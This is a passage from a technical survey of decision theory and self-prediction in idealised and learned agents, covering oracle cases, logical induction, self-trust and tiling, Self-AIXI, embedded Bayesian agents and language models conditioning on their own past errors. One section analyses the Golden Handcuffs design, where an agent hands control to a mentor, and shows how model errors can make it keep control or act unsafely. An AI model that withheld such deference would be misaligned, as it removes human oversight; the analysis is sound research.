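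Adam Bales argued in 2016 that the armour case does not refute causal decision theory, because each possible verdict on the case is supported by some version of the theory. He favoured Rabinowicz's version. Gallow objects that the versions that recommend always buying or never buying give bad advice in other cases. In one of his examples, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle says that it will land tails. A causalist who uses only the ordinary chances values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so she accepts a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow avoids this by requiring the agent to hold fixed anything causally independent of her choice when she considers choosing differently. The coin will land tails whether or not she bets, so she would lose $50 by betting.

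Spencer (2020), in *No Crystal Balls*, denies that the present could contain information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. He holds that if someone knows the coin will land tails, its chance of landing heads is no longer 1/2, so a causalist who uses the correct chance will refuse the bet. Schwarz defended a similar view of oracles. Gallow thinks that the chance stays at 1/2 and only the agent's credence should change, but that causal decision theory still gives good advice.

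In the armour case, Gallow accepts that the causal values depend on the soldier's credence about his own choice. The soldier knows he will survive, but he does not know that he would survive whatever he did. A friend who sees him buy the armour will think it probably saved his life, but one who sees him go without will think he sensibly kept his money. Gallow considers it a flaw in causal decision theory that its advice can depend on what the agent expects to do, but says the flaw is an old one. In a 1978 example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death waits in either Aleppo or Damascus, depending on where he predicted a traveller would go. The more confident the traveller becomes that she will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, even though nobody in the story has foreknowledge.

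In another of Gallow's cases, the oracle foresees the choice itself. An agent can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle announces that she will take the $1. Gallow says she should take the $100, since the announcement changes neither what she wants nor what each option would give her. If she takes the $1, she may have known that she would, but she would not have known it if she had taken the $100. Even an accurate forecast of a bad choice therefore gives the agent no reason to make it.

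### What trial and error leads to

A learner that tries options and repeats those that are rewarded may choose like an evidentialist or a causalist. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2018 that doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential choices. If a learner plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it wins an average of about $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take one box without using a model of what causes what.

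The argument assumes that the learner sees its winnings, that its choice in one round does not affect predictions in later rounds, and that the predictor foresees the act itself, even when the learner is experimenting. The last assumption fails if the learner chooses at random and the predictor knows only the probabilities.

James Bell and co-authors, including Oesterheld, studied that situation in 2021. They considered value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward from each act and come to choose the acts with the highest estimates. A learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. Suppose a policy takes one box with probability p, and the predictor independently fills the opaque box with the same probability. Then

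average winnings from one box = $1,000,000 × p

average winnings from both boxes = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

A learner that takes one box 99% of the time will average $990,000 in those rounds and $991,000 in the rounds when it takes both, so it will start to take both more often. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often and both averages fall. If the learner settles, it will take both boxes and win $1,000 a round, although always taking one box would have won $1,000,000 a round.

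Bell and co-authors proved that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, every act the policy uses is optimal given that policy. They call such a policy ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate in the long run, which requires it to keep trying every act, and that it eventually almost always chooses an act with the highest estimate. If Death knows only the traveller's probabilities, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, because any other policy makes the less likely city safer. Bell and co-authors found that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, where rewards change continuously with the policy, but that in some problems a learner normally cannot converge to one.

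In Oesterheld's case, the act is evidence about the prediction. In the case that Bell and co-authors studied, the learner's probabilities screen off its act from the prediction, just as the record of past choices did. For a program that chooses at random, which case applies can depend on whether the predictor's copy uses the same random numbers as the original. If it does, its act will match the original's, but if it draws new ones, it can show only how often the original takes each option.

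## Can an ideal learner predict itself consistently?

A learner that predicts the world must also predict its own actions, because they are part of what happens. The true description of its world includes a description of the learner. A learner that only tracks the average reward from each action doesn't need to predict what it will do next. Theorists study idealised learners with few or no limits on computing to find out whether consistent self-prediction is possible even in principle.

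### The grain of truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a positive weight, and conditions on what it observes. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied such learners in games in 1993, required a "grain of truth", meaning that the true hypothesis must be on the list. If it is, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. One can measure a learner's error by the extra bits it would need to record events using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the expected total error is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the learner runs. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, this limit is 10 bits.

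The guarantee fails if the model's hypotheses don't include the truth. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question in 30% of its runs, but the only rates it considers are 10% and 60%. With enough data, it becomes almost certain of 10%, which fits slightly better than 60%, and its forecasts stay wrong.

When a learner predicts itself, the true hypothesis has to include the learner's own calculations. To make one prediction, the learner works through every hypothesis on its list, which usually takes more computing than any single hypothesis does. The list therefore usually doesn't contain the true hypothesis.

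Adding the missing hypothesis may not help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two players who each keep a list of policies (complete rules for choosing actions) that the other might follow. Each player works out the best response to her own list, which may not be on the other player's list. If Ana adds Ben's policy to her list, her best response may change to a policy that Ben has not listed. If he adds that one, his own best response may change, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists, so finding them is another search for a fixed point.

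### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

An agent that plans ahead also needs some trust in its later self. Early work on this problem considered agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved the action safe, and its later self will follow the same rule with the same proof system. The agent cannot list everything its later self will do, so it would like to prove that any action the system proves safe is in fact safe.

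Löb's theorem, which also traps the agent in the five-and-ten problem, makes this impossible for any sensible system:

1. Suppose the agent can prove, for every action, "if the system proves that this action is safe, then it is safe."
2. Pick any action, including a disastrous one. The agent can prove this statement about it.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "a proof of X would make X true" also proves X.
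4. The system therefore proves that the disastrous action is safe.

An agent that fully endorsed its own proof system would approve everything. An agent that stops short of this can still endorse any particular conclusion it has already proved, but if it checked every later decision in advance, its later self would have nothing left to decide. It can also endorse a later self that uses a weaker proof system, but that self could endorse only a still weaker one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

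Stuart Armstrong observed in the same year that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% confident in its later conclusions, rather than certain of them, may avoid the problem. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for applicants to work on self-trust, Abram Demski says he lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they need are less suspicious.

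### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real programs do not meet this assumption. A deterministic program's output on a given input follows logically from its code and that input, yet someone who has not had time to run it may reasonably assign a probability of 0.30 that the output contains a question.

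Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of such probabilities, called logical induction, in 2016. They picture a market in which traders buy and sell tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, and the ticket's price serves as the statement's probability. Each day, a separate program proves more theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are programs that must compute their orders reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

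For example, suppose each day the market prices a ticket on some far-off digit of π being 7. If the price stayed at $0.50, a trader could sell a ticket every day and win about nine times in ten. As long as no trader can find a usable pattern in the digits, the price has to approach $0.10, even though nobody has calculated the digits yet.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for setting the prices. Each day, it looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders could gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices.

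The market can include statements about its own prices. According to the introspection theorem, a logical inductor's estimates of its current prices become approximately correct. For example, if a statement's price today is $0.30 and the market has run long enough, "today's price is between $0.29 and $0.31" costs nearly $1, and "today's price is between $0.50 and $0.60" costs nearly nothing.

Exact self-knowledge would lead to a contradiction. Let L be the statement "today's price of L is below 0.5". A ticket on L pays $1 if L is true, so it would be worth $1 if its price were plainly below 0.5 and nothing if its price were plainly above. L behaves like the contrary model, which asks a question exactly when it is given a probability below 0.5. The price of L converges to 0.5, and the market's prices continue to reflect uncertainty about which side of 0.5 it is on.

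### Self-trust with a threshold

The self-trust theorem relates today's prices to those on a later day. Let φ be a statement, p a number between 0 and 1, and Pₗ(φ) the price of φ on the later day. Write E for today's expected value, and let I be 1 if Pₗ(φ) is above p and 0 otherwise. Then, approximately,

E(φ is true × I) ≥ p × E(I)

where "φ is true" counts as 1 or 0. Dividing both sides by E(I) gives a more familiar form: given that its later price for φ will be above p, the market's probability for φ today is at least p. This has the same form as Dorst's Trust principle for modest predictors, with the market's later self as the predictor.

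To see why the inequality holds, suppose p is 0.8. The market charges $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if the later price is above 0.8, and $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if the later price is above 0.8 and φ is also true. The theorem requires the second price to be at least 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.16. A trader could buy the joint ticket for $0.10, sell eight tenths of a price ticket for $0.16, and keep the $0.06 difference. If the later price is 0.8 or lower, both tickets are worthless. If it is higher, she owes $0.80, but her joint ticket has become an ordinary ticket on φ, which she can sell for more than $0.80. A market that allowed this trade repeatedly would be exploitable.

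Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection also used bets at different times, but his principle conditions on the exact later credence. That fails for a self-referential statement like L. If L's later price is exactly 0.4, then L is true, so its probability given that price should be 1, not 0.4. A sharp threshold would also fail, because L is false whenever the later price is at least 0.5. The theorem therefore uses a soft threshold, with I rising gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price moves from p to slightly above it. When p is 0.5, a price barely above 0.5 gives I a value close to 0.

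The five-line derivation of deference requires a later self that conditions on new evidence. A logical inductor's later prices may differ only because it has computed for longer, so the theorem extends self-trust to an agent that revises its beliefs without new evidence. The theorem is weaker than Total Trust, which holds exactly for every quantity defined on a finite set of states. The error in the self-trust inequality shrinks to zero over time, but the theorem doesn't give its size on any particular day, and the inductor's early prices can be almost anything.

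### Agents that leave themselves alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. The paper says that a set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties trust their later selves in this sense and so keep the properties. Causal decision theory does not tile, because a causalist who will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a predictor who has not yet examined her, would prefer to turn herself into someone who takes one box.

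The theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. One version chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If its payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes a modification, another produces the same behaviour without one. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later decisions to trust. They want agents that can trust their later selves without knowing what those selves will do.

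In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one response at a time and is somewhat uncertain about its other responses. Bad self-predictions can hurt such an agent. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again, knowing this is its second press. It earns $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for one of each. If its credence that its other press is red is r, then the expected payoff in dollars is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. If it expects red at both presses, it will press red both times and predict itself correctly. It would still benefit from modifying itself, because it will earn $5 instead of $10.

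The main theorem says that an agent of this second kind never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

- An action that modifies the agent is worth the same as a look-alike that modifies nothing, given that the agent would do what the modification forces anyway.
- Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and cannot force a further modification.
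- The response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair of responses, which rules out the button problem.
- The agent knows that it will choose whatever maximises its expected utility, though not which action that is.
- The agent expects the action it will choose in this way to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now.

Under these assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a decision to its later self as by forcing the later action. Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe their results as "mathematical sketches" and hope to replace the idealised reasoner with something like a logical inductor. One obstacle is that an updateless agent follows its earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor are close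 to arbitrary.

### An agent that learns what it will do

The work on self-trust is about whether an agent should rely on its later decisions. In other research, an agent has explicit probabilities for its later actions and can plan with them.

AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights using its observations and rewards. To choose an action, it searches through all its possible futures. It assumes that it will choose optimally at every later step, so it doesn't need to learn what it is likely to do.

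Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, chooses each action as follows:

1. It averages over possible environments, as AIXI does, to predict what it would observe after each action.
2. It averages over possible policies to predict its own later actions. Given the history h, the probability of action a is Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h), where ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π.
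3. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, then conditions its policy weights on having taken it.

The action chosen in step 4 is at least as good as the behaviour the agent predicted for itself. As the self-model learns from these improved actions, it predicts them more often, so later calculations start from a better forecast.

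Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in performance between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero, but the proof relies on two assumptions that they do not establish. The first, called a grain of truth, is that the list of policies includes Self-AIXI's own. The second limits how much the agent can underestimate its own performance after actions it does not take, and they conjecture that it holds except for some exotic classes of environments.

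The second assumption matters for a reviewer like Professor Procrastinate, who declines every invitation because he expects not to finish the review. If he chooses as Self-AIXI does, this expectation may be wrong, because once he had accepted, he would see that it was better to finish and would write the review. He accurately predicts that he will decline, but since he never accepts, he never gets the evidence that would correct his prediction of what he would do after accepting.

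Catt and colleagues also built practical approximations of both agents for small tasks. The Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and matched it in the other two.

### Reflective oracles

The grain-of-truth assumption requires a class of programs that can contain predictors of those same programs. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found one by giving programs access to a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a number q. The given program may also query the oracle, and may even be the same program that is making the query.

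The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above q and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals q, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

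Fallenstein and colleagues proved that oracles with this property exist. An AIXI-like agent that uses such an oracle can itself be a program in the enlarged class, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. According to Meulemans and colleagues, reflective oracles can also provide the grain of truth that Self-AIXI requires.

*Seeking Collaborators* calls the oracle's power a sort of "prophecy", since a program can use it to foresee any program's output, including its own. No realistic computer could do this. The oracle also makes trust too easy, because an agent that can foresee everything its later self will do does not need to trust that later self.

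### An agent inside its own hypotheses

Self-AIXI has separate weights for environments and policies, so its own actions give it evidence about its policy but not about the rest of the world. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues use a single set of weights for both. Each of their hypotheses is a complete "universe" that assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations.

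Let w(λ | h) be the weight of universe λ after history h. The agent's self-model gives action a the probability

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

When the agent takes the action, or considers taking it, it treats the action as evidence:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

It then predicts what it will observe next, e, using the new weights:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a)

Meulemans and colleagues call this last prediction the environment model. The agent chooses the action with the best expected results according to this model, so it follows evidential decision theory. The self-model must give every available action a positive probability, because the weights after an action with zero probability would be undefined. The agent therefore needs act credences, which Levi thought a deliberating agent should not have.

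If the true universe has positive weight, both the self-model and the environment model converge to the true probabilities. Unusually, the true universe here includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's starting weights, so changing those weights also changes which universe must have positive weight.

The guarantee covers what the agent actually does and sees, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of an agent that is convinced any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic. It never departs from that behaviour, so it never learns that this belief is wrong.

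### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose an agent believes that it and the other player came from the same factory, which makes either cooperative or uncooperative agents. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in universe 1 and 0.1 in universe 2. Their choices are independent within each universe.

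| | Universe 1 | Universe 2 | Probability that the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before acting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Weight after cooperating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Weight after defecting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

If the agent cooperates, it expects 2 × 0.82 = 1.64. If it defects, it expects 3 × 0.18 + 1 × 0.82 = 1.36. So it cooperates, even though its choice has no effect on the other player. A causal reasoner would use a probability of 0.50 in both calculations and defect, expecting 2 rather than 1.

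The two universes do not provide a grain of truth, because neither describes an agent that makes this calculation and cooperates every time. This can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the other player is unrelated and always defects. The agent's own cooperation raises the weight of universe 1 to 0.9, and the other player's defection brings it back to 0.5. This repeats every round, so the agent cooperates forever and gets 0 each time, although it would have got 1 by defecting. To learn from its losses, it would need a third hypothesis, that the other player is unrelated.

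Meulemans and colleagues analyse a richer case. The agent gives probability α to the other player being an exact copy of itself and 1 − α to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same prior over policies. The agent cares only about the current round. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when its credence that the other player is a copy is above one half.

Suppose the players really are copies and α is 0.2. At first, both defect. Each round of matching choices is evidence that they are copies. If mₖ is the prior probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in all k rounds so far, the credence in a copy is

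α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

If mₖ is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three, this credence rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, so both players cooperate from the fourth round on. But if always-defecting policies make up 30% of the prior, mₖ never falls below 0.3, so the credence never exceeds 0.45 and both players defect forever.

In both cases, the players come to predict themselves and each other correctly, so whether they cooperate depends on α, not on accurate self-prediction. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. A player with proof that the other is an exact copy doesn't need this argument. It compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

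### Which of these can a computer run?

Some of these constructions are limit computable, which means a program can produce successive guesses that approach the right answer but can never compute how close they are.

| Construction | Status |
|---|---|
| Logical inductor | Computable, but far too slow to use |
| AIXI | Not even limit computable, though a nearly optimal version is |
| Self-AIXI | An ideal in its full form, but approximations run on small tasks |
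| Reflective oracle | Not computable, though some are limit computable |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Easy to compute for a few simple universes, but an ideal when its hypotheses cover all computable universes |

A practical learner must therefore approximate the ideal predictor, and its own actions can make the approximation worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies this effect in agents that plan with a learned model of how the world responds. The analysis keeps the agent's policy separate from that model and does not address self-prediction.

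Suppose training brings a learned predictor within η bits, per episode, of the ideal average over environments. Let w be the prior weight of the environment the agent is actually in, and let κ be the largest factor by which the agent reaches any situation more often than the training policy did. The predictor's total squared error is then at most

2 ln 2 × (log₂(1/w) + κη/w)

The first term is the usual loss from learning which hypothesis is true, and the second comes from the approximation. If the agent often takes an action that appeared in 1% of training episodes, κ can be 100. If its environment also has a prior weight w of 1/1,000, the bound multiplies the training error by 100,000. Suwandi proves that a penalty of this order can occur in infinitely many computable environments, even with a computable predictor. The factor 1/w disappears if the agent sees nothing before its predictions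 that distinguishes its environment from the others.

A planner may also favor actions that its model overrates. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices, and its model is accurate except after one particular sequence, where it predicts a 3/4 chance of reward instead of the true 1/4. Every other sequence has a 1/2 chance. If there are 20 choices and the agent chooses at random during training, it reaches that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the model's average error is tiny. But the planner chooses that sequence every time, because the model predicts the highest chance of reward for it.

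### Handing control to a mentor

Suwandi applies these bounds to Golden Handcuffs, a design by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen in which an agent hands control to a mentor when the best value it expects to achieve falls below a threshold. Here the agent defers by giving up a decision rather than by adopting a probability.

An agent with an approximate model might hand over control at the wrong times. Suppose possible returns range from −L to 1, the model's error shifts the probability of any event by at most b, and imperfect planning lowers the agent's estimate by at most ζ. The agent then makes the same decision as the ideal one whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than

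(L + 1)b + ζ

With L = 9, b = 0.02 and perfect planning, this margin is 0.2. If the agent raises its threshold by (L + 1)b, it will never keep control when the ideal agent would have handed it over, though it may call the mentor more often than necessary.

The guarantee is weaker in unusual situations, where a mentor might be most useful. After a history that had probability q in training, the remaining error can be as large as η/q, so the error after a one-in-a-thousand history can be a thousand times the average. The guarantee does not cover histories that never occurred in training.

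Even if an approximate agent calls the mentor exactly when the ideal agent would, its other actions may not be safe. Suwandi imagines two equally likely environments. In one, the left action earns a reward of 1 and the right action earns 0, and in the other, the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent values both actions at 0.5 and breaks the tie by going left. An approximate agent that very slightly overrates the right action goes right. Neither calls the mentor, because both expect a value well above the threshold of zero. In the environment where left is rewarded, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails.

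## What do a system's past outputs tell it?

A system can use a record of its past outputs to predict its future outputs and sometimes to learn about the world. Suppose a language model has told three users that a shop closes at six. The record is good evidence that the model will tell the next user the same thing. It is also evidence that the shop closes at six if the model got its answers from the shop's timetable, but not if it was guessing.

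The embedded Bayesian agents in the previous section treat their own actions as evidence about the rest of the world, which makes sense if a common cause may have shaped both. A learned system can make the same inference even when there is no common cause.

### Mistaking a guess for an expert's choice

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes this error in models that learn to predict an expert and then act in the expert's place. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize,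 although its chance is one half.

The expert may also be fallible. Suppose two tasks are equally likely, and the expert goes left with probability 0.9 in the first task and 0.1 in the second. The model does not know which task it faces, so it goes left or right with equal probability, and it happens to go left. It can take account of this move in two ways. If it conditions on the move, it treats it as it would treat a move by the expert:

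Cr(task 1 | left) = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the model treats the move as an intervention, meaning something set from outside that is no evidence of its causes, its credence in the first task stays at 0.5. This is correct, because the model has learned nothing about the task.

| | Credence in task 1 | Probability of going left next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | 0.5 | 0.50 |
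| After going left, if the model conditions | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| After going left, if the model intervenes | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The error also distorts what the model learns from results. Suppose left suits the first task and right suits the second, and a suitable move succeeds 80% of the time while an unsuitable one succeeds 20% of the time. The model goes left and fails. If it treated the move as an intervention, its credence in the first task falls to 0.2, and it will probably go right next time. If it conditioned on the move, its credence in the first task is still 0.69 after the failure, and it will go left again with probability 0.65.

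Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with a slot machine with several arms, one of which pays best. The expert usually knows which arm this is. The model doesn't, and it imitates the expert for 20 rounds. In three runs, the model conditioned on its own choices, and it settled on the best arm in only one of them. In another, it chose the same wrong arm in 19 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. In three other runs, the model treated its choices as interventions. It tried more arms at first and chose the best one in each of the last three rounds.

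To use interventions correctly, a system has to know what causes what. If somebody filled the boxes after seeing which one the model opened, the model's choice would determine where the prize was, and the model should take that into account. When the model can see everything the expert saw, it makes no difference whether it treats its own moves as interventions or as evidence. If it already knows which task it faces, its own move can't change that belief either way.

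### A misleading record that predicts well

The 0.82 in the table is a correct forecast. If the model conditions on its first left move, it will choose its next move by averaging over the tasks with its new credences, so it will move left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer who knows how the model works should make the same forecast. The first move is therefore strong evidence about the model's next move but no evidence about the task.

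The model's mistake helps make it predictable. After two left moves, the probability of a third is 0.89. Without feedback, the model will settle into going left either about 90% or about 10% of the time, depending on which early moves it happened to make. In half of all runs, it will settle into the rate that suits the wrong task.

If the model treats its moves as interventions, it will go left with probability 0.5 every time until it gets feedback, and its past moves don't help predict the next one. So after a single left move, the probability that the next move is also left is 0.82 for one system and 0.50 for another.

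A system that does not know which kind it is can use its record to find out. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and then observes itself going left twice. The second left move had a probability of 0.82 if the system conditions on its own moves and 0.50 if it does not, so its credence that it does rises to 0.62. It should now expect a third left move with probability 0.74. This inference is sound because the moves came from the process the system is trying to identify.

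Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". This is true of the hidden facts that the expert knew and the model did not, but the model can learn about its own tendencies from its actions.

### Expecting oneself to play badly

A model can also go wrong by choosing its current action as if a less competent agent will choose the later ones. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this problem predictor-policy incoherence.

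In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever she plays afterwards, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and its user then asks it to play as the winners did. Half of the random players start with a heart and half of those win, so 1/4 of all players win this way. Another 1/8 win by choosing three diamonds. Only a third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model does so only a third of the time.

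If the model started with a diamond, it would play two more, as every winner who started that way did, so it would be certain to win. But the model's first move reflects how random players would continue, and only a quarter of them would play two more diamonds. The reviewer who wrongly expected not to finish made the same mistake.

The repair is to retrain the model on its own games and again ask it to play like the winners. Each round of this doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, because a diamond start now wins every time and a heart start wins half the time:

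| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model that imitates their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and rounds and a single win-or-lose reward at the end, provided the original model gives every action some probability. The retraining works because the later moves in the new data are the model's own, which makes its predictions of what follows a diamond more accurate.

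Retraining also removes the delusion about the expert's hidden knowledge. In the example with two tasks, the model's own first move is left half the time in either task. A model that learns from those moves will find no connection between going left and the first task, so conditioning on a left move leaves its credence in that task at 0.5, just as intervening does.

Douglas and colleagues tested both claims with small models. In a padlock game, the player flips 15 switches to match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same and the last five vary. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it came to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches, even though it was only guessing how to set them. After retraining on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, the model no longer predicted that its guesses would be right, and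 the gap between its forecasts and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still did not know the last five digits.

The other experiment trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. This type of model learns sequences of game states and results, and plays by continuing a sequence marked as a win. It then played against a random opponent, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. When it moved first, its average score was 0.71, rising to 0.82 after one retraining on its own games and 0.83 after two. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem allows this, since it guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit, but the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence.

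### Reading one's own mistakes

A language model has a record of its own outputs in every conversation, because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this can produce delusions of the kind Ortega and colleagues described. If a model guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, the text it continues now names Maxwell as the author, and the model may treat the guess as established.

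Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's earlier errors affect its later ones. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99%, half of all runs would have lasted about 69 turns without an error.

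Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

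With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of planted errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in models of every size. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because training rewards a model for producing the most likely continuation of a text.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose 90% of the writers in the training data make errors 1% of the time, and the other 10% make them 30% of the time. With no information about a writer, a predictor assigns an error a probability of 0.04. After one error, it assigns the next a probability of 0.23, which is sensible when the writer is a stranger. If the predictor also writes the next answer, its forecast becomes its own error rate. The experimenters had made the planted errors, so those errors were no evidence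 of what the model could do, but they became an accurate guide to its behaviour because it followed them.

### Does reasoning first prevent it?

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models were trained with rewards for correct answers, which may have weakened their tendency to merely continue the text. The researchers also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

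Asking a model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still did worse when their history contained more errors. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up context space and introduced further errors. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

Reasoning models have more trouble when the errors are wrong attempts at the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard competition problems, one wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the solution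 was wrong did not restore their accuracy.

The drafts in this experiment came from selected open models, so most of the results concern other systems' errors. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, and its results gradually got worse. Taking a majority vote over the same model's independent attempts improved its results. The vote also uses the model's own outputs, but no attempt can influence another.

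Errors within a single piece of reasoning have less uniform effects. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), experimenters planted an error partway through a model's reasoning and let it continue. The model reached the right answer without correcting the error in 45.3% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%. A simpler method of classifying the cases put the last figure at 43.0%, so the proportions depend heavily on the method used.

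### Copying a value and repeating an action

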